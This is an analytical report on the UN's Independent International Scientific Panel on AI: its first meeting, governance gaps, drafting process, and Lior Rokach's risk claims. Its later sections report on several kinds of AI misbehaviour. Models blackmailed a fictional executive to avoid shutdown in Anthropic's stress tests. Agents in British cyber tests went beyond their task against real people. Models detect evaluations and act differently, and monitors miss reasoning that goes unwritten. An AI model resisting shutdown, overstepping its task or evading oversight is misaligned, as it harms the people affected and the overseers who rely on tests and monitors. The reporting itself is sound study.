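On 8 March the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, published *AI panel races against time* under Guterres's name. According to a note at the end, the text is excerpted from his remarks to the first meeting, though it looks like an opinion article. The wording is almost identical to the UN's transcript. The few differences include the greeting "Dear Panel members" and the title "Ambassador" before the names of the Global Dialogue's two co-chairs. The note also places the meeting in New York. Guterres was in New York, but the meeting was virtual, according to the caption of the United Nations' *Secretary-General Attends First Meeting of Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

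The newspaper cut the beginning and end of the speech. It removed the welcome, Guterres's recollection of meeting some of the members in India, the paragraph in which he called the Panel the first of its kind, his closing thanks, and his introduction of the officials in charge of the secretariat. An editor would naturally drop these parts, but the last cut affects the meaning. The column keeps his statement that the members are independent of the United Nations but omits what he told them immediately afterwards, that Gill's office coordinates the Panel's secretariat and that the ITU and UNESCO help to staff it.

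Guterres doesn't appear to have written a separate article about the meeting. The Daily Tribune had already made one column, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, by combining his remarks at the opening of the Delhi summit with his 12 February statement on the members' appointment. That column also ends with a note that it consists of excerpts.

### Errors in the press reports

Some news reports said Guterres had asked the Panel to do things it isn't allowed to do. The Nepali news site Ratopati reported in *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Standards for Artificial Intelligence* that he had called on the Panel "to establish clear global policies, safety standards, and accountability frameworks". It added that members would prepare recommendations on ethical standards and international cooperation. Guterres asked for none of this. Ratopati warns that AI translated the article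 and may have introduced mistakes. Even so, the error is unfortunate, because less than three weeks earlier the American delegate had accused the UN of trying to regulate AI.

The news agency AFP made a subtler mistake about the speech of 20 February. Its report, which Arab News ran as *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026), said the Panel aimed to make human control of AI "a technical reality". Guterres had called this "our goal", and by "our" he probably meant the UN or governments in general, since he had just said that science informs and humans decide.

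One misquotation seems to have started at the UN. Guterres said on 3 March that "the stakes for safe and responsible AI could not be greater". UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity* replaced the stakes with "the need for shared understanding" and for safe and responsible AI. Three days after the meeting, The Manila Times' *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026) said he described a need for "collective action", and used this to support its own call for a framework of rules. Guterres didn't ask the Panel to write rules, though he may well agree with the newspaper about them.

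## What the first meeting settled and what it left open

The official accounts of 3 March record only one decision by the members, the election of Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The accounts do not indicate that the members set up working groups that day or agreed on how to write a report.

### Who was on the call

Lior Rokach, an Israeli computer scientist on the Panel, told the Jewish news agency JNS in an interview that the members would meet on Zoom (*Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*).

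In his address, Guterres named five guests. Three were senior UN officials: Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy; Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU; and Khaled El-Enany, who heads UNESCO. The other two were the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They had a practical interest in what the Panel would deliver by July because they had to choose the Dialogue's main topics. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), El Salvador told the General Assembly on 12 February, on behalf of both countries, that they wanted the Panel and the Dialogue to coordinate and complement each other.

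It is unclear whether the guests stayed for the election. The resolution doesn't restrict who may attend the Panel's meetings, so staying wouldn't have broken any rule. But the members are supposed to be independent of governments and the UN, and they might have preferred to choose their leaders without ambassadors and agency heads on the call.

The UN does not appear to have published an agenda or minutes, and on 1 July its home page for the Panel had no heading for meeting records. It is therefore unknown how many members attended, who else, if anyone, stood for election, and how members voted. The UN's FAQ attributes the election to "the Panel's 40 members", which may mean that all forty took part or may just refer to the Panel as a whole.

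In June the European Union asked the co-chairs for safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations, according to the UN transcript. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden called for meeting summaries and records of deliberation in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). These requests conflict less than they seem to, because the Panel could publish its agendas and decisions without disclosing who argued for what.

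### The co-chairs

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and, according to the UN's list of members, the world's most cited computer scientist. His most useful experience for the Panel was probably chairing the International AI Safety Report. Its rulebook, the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, gave him an advisory panel of 31 national nominees and one from the UN, required at least two meetings with them for each report, and made the secretariat responsible for delivering it on time. He had nothing similar when he started at the Panel.

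He also knew the UN better than most of his colleagues did. The UK government lists him as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General and other senior officials. This ties him to the UN, and the Panel is meant to be independent of the UN, though the resolution bars only UN employees from serving on it.

Ressa is a journalist, not a scientist, and co-founded the Philippine news website Rappler. She has been a target of the kind of online abuse the Panel studies. She told the General Assembly in June that she had received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and that legal cases had followed, though her government was no longer trying to jail her. A journalist is useful in leading the Panel because its main readers are diplomats and ministers, and the forty specialists need somebody who can tell them when outsiders won't understand a paragraph.

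Both co-chairs are known for their warnings. In June, Ressa reminded the General Assembly that she had spoken there a year earlier of an "information Armageddon", and Bengio had spent years reviewing the risks of advanced AI. A government more interested in AI's benefits could reasonably have wanted one co-chair who worked mainly on those. India told the pair in June that risks should not become the Panel's sole focus. But the co-chairs have little formal power to skew the report. The only task the General Assembly assigned specifically to them was to hear governments' views at its briefings, and their role in the FAQ is to "facilitate" the Panel.

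The co-chairs meet the resolution's rules. The resolution doesn't define a developed or a developing country, but Canada is clearly developed and the Philippines is clearly developing. Electing a man and a woman from different continents also fits the instruction to consider gender and geography.

Ressa's appointment may exceed the resolution's limit of two Americans on the Panel. She is a dual citizen of the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, and Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer already fill the two American places. The UN evidently counted Ressa only as a Filipino. This is defensible, because the resolution doesn't explain how to treat dual citizens, but on a strict reading she is a third American. The American delegate objected to the Panel's composition, but the UN's summary of the February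 debate doesn't show her raising this point.

The members apparently elected no vice-chairs on 3 March or in the following six months, though they were allowed three. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names no officers other than the two co-chairs, and neither did the UN's list of members in September. The draft resolution of May 2025 had provided for two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, presumably so that each region would hold one post. The June draft made the vice-chairs optional. Without vice-chairs, the Panel has no officers from Africa, Eastern Europe, or Latin America and the Caribbean, though 15 of its 40 members come from those regions.

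### The secretariat

Gill's office coordinates the secretariat with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat has an "enabling" role. It handles logistics and administration and provides "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but may not direct the scientific work.

Governments had not wanted to leave all this to Gill's office. Tony Oweke of CFR, who negotiated for the developing countries, says that several UN bodies have overlapping responsibilities for AI and compete for a shrinking pool of donations. He says they fight over mandates, lobby governments against one another and interpret rules to suit themselves. An office that ran the Panel's secretariat alone would have gained an advantage over the others, and might have used the Panel to promote its own programmes. The General Assembly therefore asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system,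 including a working group of the UN bodies active in AI.

The arrangement is a compromise in which other agencies supply staff, but the office that governments were wary of still coordinates them. The secretariat's role also seems to have grown slightly. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to give only administrative and logistical support and to stay out of decisions on procedure and content. "Substantive support" is broader and could cover anything from finding studies to preparing a draft, although the Panel has to ask for it.

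Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, because Gill's office has a policy mandate of its own. Their criticism doesn't come from opponents of the project, since Dignum served on the Advisory Body, which first proposed the Panel. Neither they nor Oweke gives an example of UN staff influencing the Panel's text. The assurance in the preliminary report that the Panel had "full discretion" over its content comes from the Panel itself.

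Mila, Bengio's institute, reported that several members of its community, outside the secretariat, had also contributed to the preliminary report. In June the United Kingdom asked how members and non-members had divided the drafting. Ressa had already told delegates that the people who support the Panel have "clear and limited roles", but neither co-chair explained what those roles were.

### Why the members had no rules to follow

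The resolution sets no quorum or voting threshold and has no procedure for recording dissent. It doesn't specify who reviews drafts, how long the co-chairs serve or how to replace a member who resigns. The members' first decision was to elect the co-chairs, and the resolution has no procedure for that either.

Oweke argued that these gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague text rather than none. The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, approval of reports and the role of experts, and a smaller bureau that administers them. The 2025 negotiators had removed the proposed plenary from the AI resolution, so Oweke concluded that the Panel's co-chairs and any vice-chairs would have to write the rules as well as apply them. In June, Bengio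 described the members agreeing on procedures together, which suggests that they shared this work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, had proposed a more detailed model, in which reports would carry notes of dissenting opinions. A council of states could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority on each change. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. The group thought this would encourage governments to support the findings, and noted that the General Assembly uses the same threshold for its most important questions.

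That plan would have settled who decides when people disagree, but it would also have let a large enough group of governments rewrite a scientific finding they disliked. Leaving the rules to the members avoided this and probably saved time, because a council of states would have needed to meet, debate and vote before July. But outsiders can't easily find out what the rules are or check whether the members follow them.

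The United Kingdom urged the members in February to publish their procedures, and on 19 June it asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs described how members drafted the report and registered disagreement, but did not say whether the Panel would publish the methodology. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published methodology on 8 July, a week after the preliminary report came out.

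### What Guterres asked for, and the timetable in March

Guterres has no authority to direct the Panel's members, so the list of tasks he gave them, from working methods to a finished assessment, was a forecast or a request. The resolution lets the Panel set up working groups "as needed", which means the members could have decided not to form any.

The members had less choice about the deadline, because the resolution requires the Panel to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which the UN had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. They had some freedom over what to present. The FAQ described the planned document as an "inaugural annual report", but Bengio said in June that the members had decided on a preliminary assessment.

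| Matter | Position on 3 March | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Members elected Bengio and Ressa | Both still in office in September |
| Vice-chairs | No record of an election | None listed by September |
| Working groups | Guterres expected the members to form some | Seven, formed by June |
| Disagreements | No agreed procedure | Members agreed in April that dissenters could register an objection but not block the report |
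| First report | Due at the Geneva dialogue in July | Preliminary report on 1 July, with the first annual report to follow in 2027 |
| First meeting in person | Expected in June, according to Rokach | Madrid, April |

News reports and officials have sometimes confused these stages. In April, the UN News article *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) announced that the Panel was beginning work on its study, but according to the FAQ, substantive work began in February. The European Union's delegate told the June meeting that the Panel "was constituted in March", though the General Assembly had appointed its members in February.

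The article by Lennon and Mohamed also shows that much was still undecided a month after the first meeting. They interviewed Panel member Mennatallah El-Assady, who discussed when to rely on human expertise and when to automate, public computing infrastructure, including more languages and cultures in AI models, and watermarks to identify AI-generated content. The article presented these only as examples of subjects the first report "could" include.

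Rokach told JNS in the week of 3 March that the Panel would first meet in person in June, only weeks before its report was due. By early April, however, the Panel was preparing to meet, and it gathered in Madrid later that month, with less than three months left. It isn't clear whether the plan changed or Rokach was mistaken.

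## How the members organised their work between March and June

On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out, Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in New York on how the Panel had written it. The UN's automatic transcript of the briefing contains mistakes, such as Uruguay's delegate congratulating 42 Panel members instead of 40. Its description of the working method is clear enough, though, and comes mostly from Bengio.

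### The seven working groups

Bengio said the members had picked seven subjects together, looking for pressing themes on which governments would need to cooperate. The transcript garbles the last of the seven, so the names below come from the panel's website. Each subject has its own chapter in the preliminary report.

| Working group | Chapter starts on page |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 27 |
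| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | 31 |
| Economic implications | 33 |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | 34 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 37 |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 40 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 42 |

The next part of the report begins on page 45, so the chapters average less than three pages. The economics chapter is the shortest, although its group had to cover jobs, productivity and development.

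Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. This was quick and probably kept people motivated, but it couldn't supply expertise that the Panel lacked. If the forty members divided evenly, each group had five or six. Leslie Teo was the only former economist, so most of the economics group must have come from other fields. At the press conference on 1 July, also transcribed automatically by UN Transcripts, Ressa said Teo had gone through much of the economic material with the others and that she had learned a lot from it.

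Each group had a facilitator, who volunteered for the job. Facilitators kept their groups on schedule, made sure drafts circulated, and raised problems at the weekly plenary of the whole Panel. They had no extra say in the discussions. Another member often presented the group's work to the plenary when that made more sense.

The members agreed unanimously that everyone could read every group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow how it reached decisions. Bengio supported this because the groups might otherwise work in isolation or cover the same ground twice. Their subjects overlap a good deal. For example, children's rights come under human rights and child safety under culture and autonomy, so a study of chatbots and teenagers could go in either chapter. Open drafts also made it easier to write the second part of the report, which has eight findings that cut across the groups.

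The reference list suggests that the groups' texts were combined late. Its 386 entries include three for the same OECD volume on school results and two for the same study of chatbots that flatter users. These harmless duplicates probably arose because the groups kept separate lists and nobody had time to merge them properly.

### Madrid

The members first met in person in Madrid. The meeting opened on 22 April in the lower house of the Spanish parliament, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, spoke at the opening. The speaker of the house and the ministers for foreign affairs and digital transformation also took part, and Guterres joined by video link.

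In a political speech, Sánchez said that a small group of companies was deciding the direction of AI, that "silent colonialism" was taking place around the world, and that an oligarchy was forming that served only its own interests. He wanted "common rules for all". The members had to begin drafting a non-prescriptive report straight after their host told them what governments should do, but nothing in Bengio's account suggests that the speech affected the text.

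The Panel also visited IE University, a private university in Madrid, for a symposium with its academics on the regulatory, scientific and social problems that AI raises. According to IE University, the two groups also discussed public trust in AI. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the Panel's work benefited from such exchanges. The plenary in Madrid lasted three days, so if the ceremony and the symposium took place during it, the members had less than three days to work on the report.

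The members had ten weeks until publication. Bengio told the General Assembly that the discussions of the report's structure and scope came out of the Madrid meeting, and that all the members had contributed to the structure. The report has four parts. The first defines AI and explains how it differs from earlier technologies, the second presents the eight cross-cutting findings, the third contains the seven groups' chapters, and the fourth covers gaps in the evidence, the limits of the mandate and the next steps.

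The members decided to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. They also concentrated on general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, and gave less space to systems that do a single job, such as reading X-rays. Bengio didn't say which of these choices the members made in Madrid and which later online.

An editorial group, which Bengio called the "agile group", also grew out of informal discussions in Madrid. It had at least one volunteer from each working group, met every week and was open to any Panel member. It made urgent editorial decisions, passed information between the working groups and took on tasks that nobody else was doing. Diplomats, UN officials and experts had discussed something similar at a meeting in New York on 5 February. The notes in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) list a "small and empowered core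 writing team" among the things that effective scientific panels rely on. The Panel's version was looser, with volunteer members and open membership, but it also let a few people settle details without calling all forty together.

Bengio called the Madrid meeting "an unequivocal success", said more retreats would be vital, and then asked the delegates to help pay for them. The Panel has no budget that would guarantee another such meeting. Spain was already one of its donors.

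### The weekly routine

Most members had two or three meetings a week: their working group, the plenary and, especially towards the end, the editorial group. According to the United Nations text of the preliminary report, the Panel held over 60 virtual meetings. The weekly routine would have produced about 120 between early March and mid-June, counting the seven groups and the plenary but not the editorial group. The reported total may leave out some meetings, or the groups may have started late.

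A late start seems more likely. At the full rate of nine meetings a week, 60 meetings would take just under seven weeks. Ressa said on 1 July that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half", with figures that ran through May. The members therefore probably spent March and much of April deciding how to work, and did most of the writing after Madrid.

According to the report, three people from the United Nations University helped the members with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on content. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office, but does not describe their work. This only partly answers the United Kingdom's question in June about how members and non-members had shared the drafting.

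### The rule for disagreement

Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on most issues across national differences, and that these differences had not been the hardest part. She didn't say exactly what was, but she described "moments of hair-tearing frustration" and a debate that ranged from risks to opportunities.

The members sought consensus on the text. Any member could challenge wording, add evidence or state that they couldn't support a particular formulation, and the members then negotiated. When they couldn't all agree, Bengio said, they sometimes kept to points that had "a sufficient majority". He didn't say how large that majority had to be, and the members may never have set a figure.

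In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one person's objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would have time at the end of the writing period to read the complete text and give it a final "go/no-go". A member who still disagreed could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not veto the majority's view or stop publication.

In the end no member used this right. "It didn't happen", Bengio told the delegates, because the members had managed to negotiate.

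The disclaimer at the front of the report describes a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). So each member accepted the report as a whole, but some may disagree with parts of it.

The sign-off worked well against the danger the members had in mind, a single person blocking publication, and it didn't require a vote on every sentence. But it was less suited to bringing out smaller disagreements, because a member who disliked one paragraph had little reason to dissent publicly over it, particularly after four months of work with the same colleagues. The 2025 Oxford Martin proposal for notes of dissenting opinions might have drawn out more of these disagreements. Ressa said that dissent within the drafting "stays visible",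 but she must have meant visible to other members, because outsiders can't see who objected to what.

### The floor and the ceiling

Ressa told the General Assembly that when forty scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said delegates should therefore treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She repeated the phrase on 1 July and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on".

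Consensus tends to remove the more speculative warnings. The clearest example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and each generation speeds up work on the next. When Russia asked about it in June, Bengio, a co-chair, replied that the report raised the question "very briefly" and that it "deserves more". He discussed it at greater length at the press conference. He said that AI was already writing the vast majority of the code for new models at the leading companies, and that some people at those companies thought the full process might be 18 months or two years away. He called himself agnostic about the date but warned that "we're not ready".

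The members' compromises left out views at both ends of the range. Members who found the warnings overdone, or who expected larger benefits than the evidence yet supports, also had to compromise. The omitted views may therefore be more hopeful than the report in some places and more alarming in others.

Of Ressa's two words, "center" seems closer than "floor" to what the process would produce. "Floor" would be accurate only if all forty members accepted every warning in the text, and the disclaimer rules out that assumption. The working standard was a sufficient majority, so a few members may be less worried than the report they signed would suggest.

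An agreed sentence also doesn't show how many members hold a view. A government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe would want to know whether three of the forty members think it plausible or thirty do. The participants at the February meeting had warned against both under-claiming because of uncertainty and over-claiming through false certainty. According to the United Nations Foundation, they recommended making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them. Ressa's remark does guard against under-claiming, but readers have to take the additional concern on trust, since no evidence is given for anything beyond the agreed minimum.

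On 1 July, Bengio said that economists who disagree about the effects of AI typically have different expectations of what it will be able to do in a few years. An explanation like this is useful to a government, which can prepare for each possibility without first deciding which economist is right. The Panel might do better to describe its members' disagreements in the same way, without naming anyone.

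### From an annual report to a preliminary one

In its FAQ, the United Nations had promised an annual report for July. Bengio told the General Assembly it was "clear from the beginning" that the members couldn't produce a comprehensive one in the few months they had, so they decided to publish a preliminary assessment first and the annual report in 2027. He didn't say when they decided this. In early April, Lennon and Mohamed still wrote only of the Panel's "first report".

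The change affected more than the title. The members took much of their evidence on AI's capabilities and risks from existing syntheses, and Ressa named Bengio's International AI Safety Report as an important source. They also had little time to consult anyone outside the Panel. In June, Bengio spoke of "potentially" setting up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders, and the report's account of how the members produced it mentions no outside review. Tony Oweke of CFR points out that the slow cycles of the climate and biodiversity panels leave time for extensive review of drafts. The Panel gave up that time to meet its deadline, so it was accurate to call the report "preliminary".

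It is less clear whether a preliminary report meets the General Assembly's requirement for an annual one. The members presented a report at the Global Dialogue, which was the main purpose of the requirement, and no delegate complained in June. But UN texts are not entirely consistent on this point. The United Nations press release of 1 July refers to the Panel's "first comprehensive report in 2027", while the Panel's own website refers to its "next annual report", which suggests that the July report was also an annual one.

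The members left several subjects for thematic briefs. Ressa said they had discussed briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work, and perhaps others on space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The European Union suggested nine subjects, including education, jobs, cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state groups. The brief the Panel published in September was about AI agents, which neither Ressa nor the EU had named as a possible subject.

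### "The answer is it doesn't"

Uruguay spoke first from the floor on 19 June, for the G77 and China. It asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering to give developing countries fair access to technology and infrastructure. It also asked how the Panel would approach financing, technology transfer and intellectual property, and whether the July report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations".

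When Bengio next spoke, he responded that the Panel does not produce recommendations. Governments would bring their own values and choices to the Global Dialogue and decide there what to do with the evidence. If the Panel made those choices for them, he said, it would quickly become politicised and its members would find it hard to stick to the facts.

Ressa agreed that policy was the delegates' job, but confused matters by adding, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She may have misspoken, or the software may have transcribed her incorrectly. On 1 July she said more clearly that the Panel was "not prescribing policy".

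Several delegations still expected recommendations after Bengio's answer. China hoped that those in the report would be "practical, effective, and actionable", and Kenya looked forward to them. Bangladesh asked how the recommendations could prevent dependency on large technology companies, and the Philippines suggested that the Panel develop some specifically for developing countries. India aligned itself with the G77 statement but urged the Panel to avoid "policy prescription", so the bloc was not united on whether the Panel should make recommendations.

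The request seems to conflict with the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which the same governments had adopted by consensus ten months earlier. Differences in staffing may help explain it. A government with many AI specialists can turn a scientific assessment into policy by itself, but one with two or three officials working on AI may need advice on what to try first.

On 1 July, an AFP reporter said that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the science and it hadn't worked, and asked whether being unable to make recommendations limited the Panel. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep the two apart. He added that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the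 Panel, as many of their colleagues do.

That example supports only part of his case, because governments don't approve the Panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries. His stronger reason is that governments would have a motive to attack the evidence behind recommendations they disliked, and the United States had already accused the UN of trying to regulate AI.

The Panel can still do more for the G77 than describe the problem. In June, South Korea asked it to advise on the value and limits of existing governance efforts, and the brief on governance instruments that Ressa mentioned would do roughly that. If researchers have measured whether a particular law or safety test reduced harm, the members can report the result, and a small ministry can draw the obvious conclusion without a recommendation from the Panel.

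## Lior Rokach's priorities: safety, security and early warning

Panel member Lior Rokach is a professor at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel who has co-founded four AI companies and holds more than 20 patents. In the week of the first meeting, before the Panel had any procedures, he told JNS that he would "stress the field of AI safety". By this he meant making sure that AI works as its designers intended, and developing a control system to stop it from harming people by accident. He expected other members to take up jobs, education and sustainability.

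He went into more detail in *'AI tsunami is here'*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post. Much of it is about Israel, which he thinks should invest heavily in AI education because it can't match the United States or China in computing power. The rest lists risks, supported by several striking findings. He doesn't name the studies behind most of these findings, so readers may want to check where they came from and whether they still hold.

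### Accidents and attacks

In the article, AI safety means preventing unintended harm, mainly through good design. Rokach's example is a system that accidentally recommends the wrong medication to a patient. AI security deals with people who exploit AI maliciously, for instance to commit fraud or cyberattacks. He had been less precise in March, when JNS reported that he included both the medication example and the fight against hacking in keeping AI safe.

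The distinction between safety and security depends on whether somebody meant to cause the harm, and it affects how to test a system. A hospital mostly needs to know how often a prescribing tool goes wrong with ordinary patients. If the tool fails once in a million cases, the hospital may accept that. The same failure rate is much less reassuring when there is an attacker, who can search for an input that causes the failure and then use it repeatedly.

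Safety and security overlap. Somebody could tamper with a patient's record so that the system recommends the wrong drug, which would turn Rokach's safety example into a security one. He points out that developers train models to please their users, and that attackers exploit this to get around the models' safeguards. In that case, a design problem makes the attack possible.

An incident in Britain is harder to classify. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task. The Institute says this was one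 of several such incidents across the sector, including the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

Nobody at the Institute intended the harm, so by Rokach's definition this was a safety failure. But it would presumably have looked like an attack to the people affected, and the Institute responded largely with security measures. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

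Rokach's distinction is more useful for explaining why something went wrong than for choosing a defence, because restricting a system's internet access limits the damage whether or not anyone meant to cause it. The Panel didn't organise its work around the distinction. It has separate working groups for security and reliability, and the only kind of safety mentioned in any group's name is child safety. A case like the British one could belong to both the security and reliability groups.

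### The gap between American and Ethiopian culture

Rokach wrote that AI systems are 79% accurate on questions about American culture and 12% accurate on questions about Ethiopian culture. He probably took the figures from the International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues), which gives both and describes AI's abilities as "jagged", as Rokach does. The figures originally come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test of everyday knowledge.

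Myung and colleagues wrote 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as which street food people like. They asked native speakers from 16 countries and regions, usually five for each question. A model's answer counted as correct if it included any answer these people had given.

The 79% and 12% are averages across 16 models, some of them much weaker than the best. The researchers also asked the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the 12% partly measures how well the models handled Amharic. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Rokach mentioned the language. The table shows how much the language matters for individual models. Its last row comes from *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which reran the questions.

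| Model | US, in English | Ethiopia, in Amharic | Ethiopia, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 26% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 35% | 41% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 81% | 1% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 (2026 rerun) | 80% | 35% | 42% |

HyperCLOVA X, a South Korean model, answered almost nothing in Amharic but did about as well as GPT-4 on the same questions in English. It evidently contained some information about Ethiopia that it couldn't use in Amharic. The scoring may also have raised the models' results on the American questions, because people gave an average of 4.4 acceptable answers to each, compared with about 2.6 to each Ethiopian question.

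Even so, a large gap remains in English, and GPT-4.1 did no better than GPT-4 had two years earlier. (The two rounds used slightly different prompts and scoring, so differences of a few points don't mean much.)

It is hard to tell how newer models compare. One team in the 2026 competition scored 98% on the Ethiopian questions, but Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that the latest models had been trained on the test questions, which had been public since 2024. The same team scored 97% on Arabic questions about Algeria, which was in the original test, but only 32% on those about neighbouring Morocco, for which the organisers had just collected new answers. The Moroccan score is probably a better measure of the system's knowledge.

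Rokach was right that AI knows far less about Ethiopia than about the United States, but 12% was already a poor description of the leading models when he cited it. The missing detail about language matters because a model that doesn't know a country needs different training from one that can't follow its language. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that examined the two failures separately. When researchers played recordings to two of the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the models identified the African language only 2% and 4% of the time. Teaching those models more facts about Africa would make little difference until they could understand the question.

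### Virology

Better evidence supports Rokach's claim that leading models have matched or outperformed experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

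The questions were deliberately hard, as the experts' low scores show, and o3 still got more than half of them wrong. A written test also can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the physical work. AI companies faced that question in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. This is a reason for caution, although failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it.

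Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the report found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond PhD level, and that agents with access to search or programming tools were becoming more useful for parts of biological design.

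Rokach's claim to JNS that it is very easy to get around models' safeguards is less well supported. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards were improving, though every system the Institute tested still had weaknesses. Rokach's article is closer to this finding, describing safeguards as "often" fragile.

### Models that suspect a test

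Rokach also warned that models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Bengio and colleagues had pointed out in February that this could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, by December 2026, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

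Rokach's claim was about behaviour, and a model might suspect a test every time yet act exactly as it would elsewhere. Researchers would like to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion, but when it suspects a test 96% of the time, they have very few cases without it. The Panel has a particular reason to worry about this, since it relies on other people's tests.

Developers can also monitor models in use. One common method, according to the AI Security Institute, is to have a second AI system review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. This gives some protection against a model that behaves well only in tests, but it works less well if the written reasoning leaves out what would have alerted the monitor.

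### The blackmail experiments

Rokach's most alarming example came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He wrote that models in its stress tests had resorted to blackmailing "hypothetical employees" to avoid a shutdown. This is accurate, and the employees were fictional, as he indicated.

Anthropic published the experiments in June 2025. Its researchers invented a company and gave a model access to the company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers this way, and many threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

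The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these percentages don't predict how often blackmail would happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

The experiments also provide some evidence for Rokach's point about tests. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so something else may explain part of the difference. But if suspecting a test made the model behave better, a clean test result from a more suspicious model would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

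Rokach went further than the evidence when he wrote that AI systems "will inevitably learn to manipulate humans to maintain their power". The experiments showed that models could do this under pressure in an invented story. They didn't show that every future system will, or that developers can't train the behaviour out. The incidents of 2026 make his general concern more credible, because agents acted against real people without anyone intending it, but the Institute doesn't say that its agents were trying to protect themselves.

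Much of Rokach's case came from Anthropic. Besides the blackmail tests, he cited the company's teams that look for weaknesses in models, its data on how AI affects jobs, and its figures on AI use in Israel. Anthropic chose to publish all of this, and Rokach could not have cited similar experiments if a company had kept the results private.

### Whether AI can have new ideas

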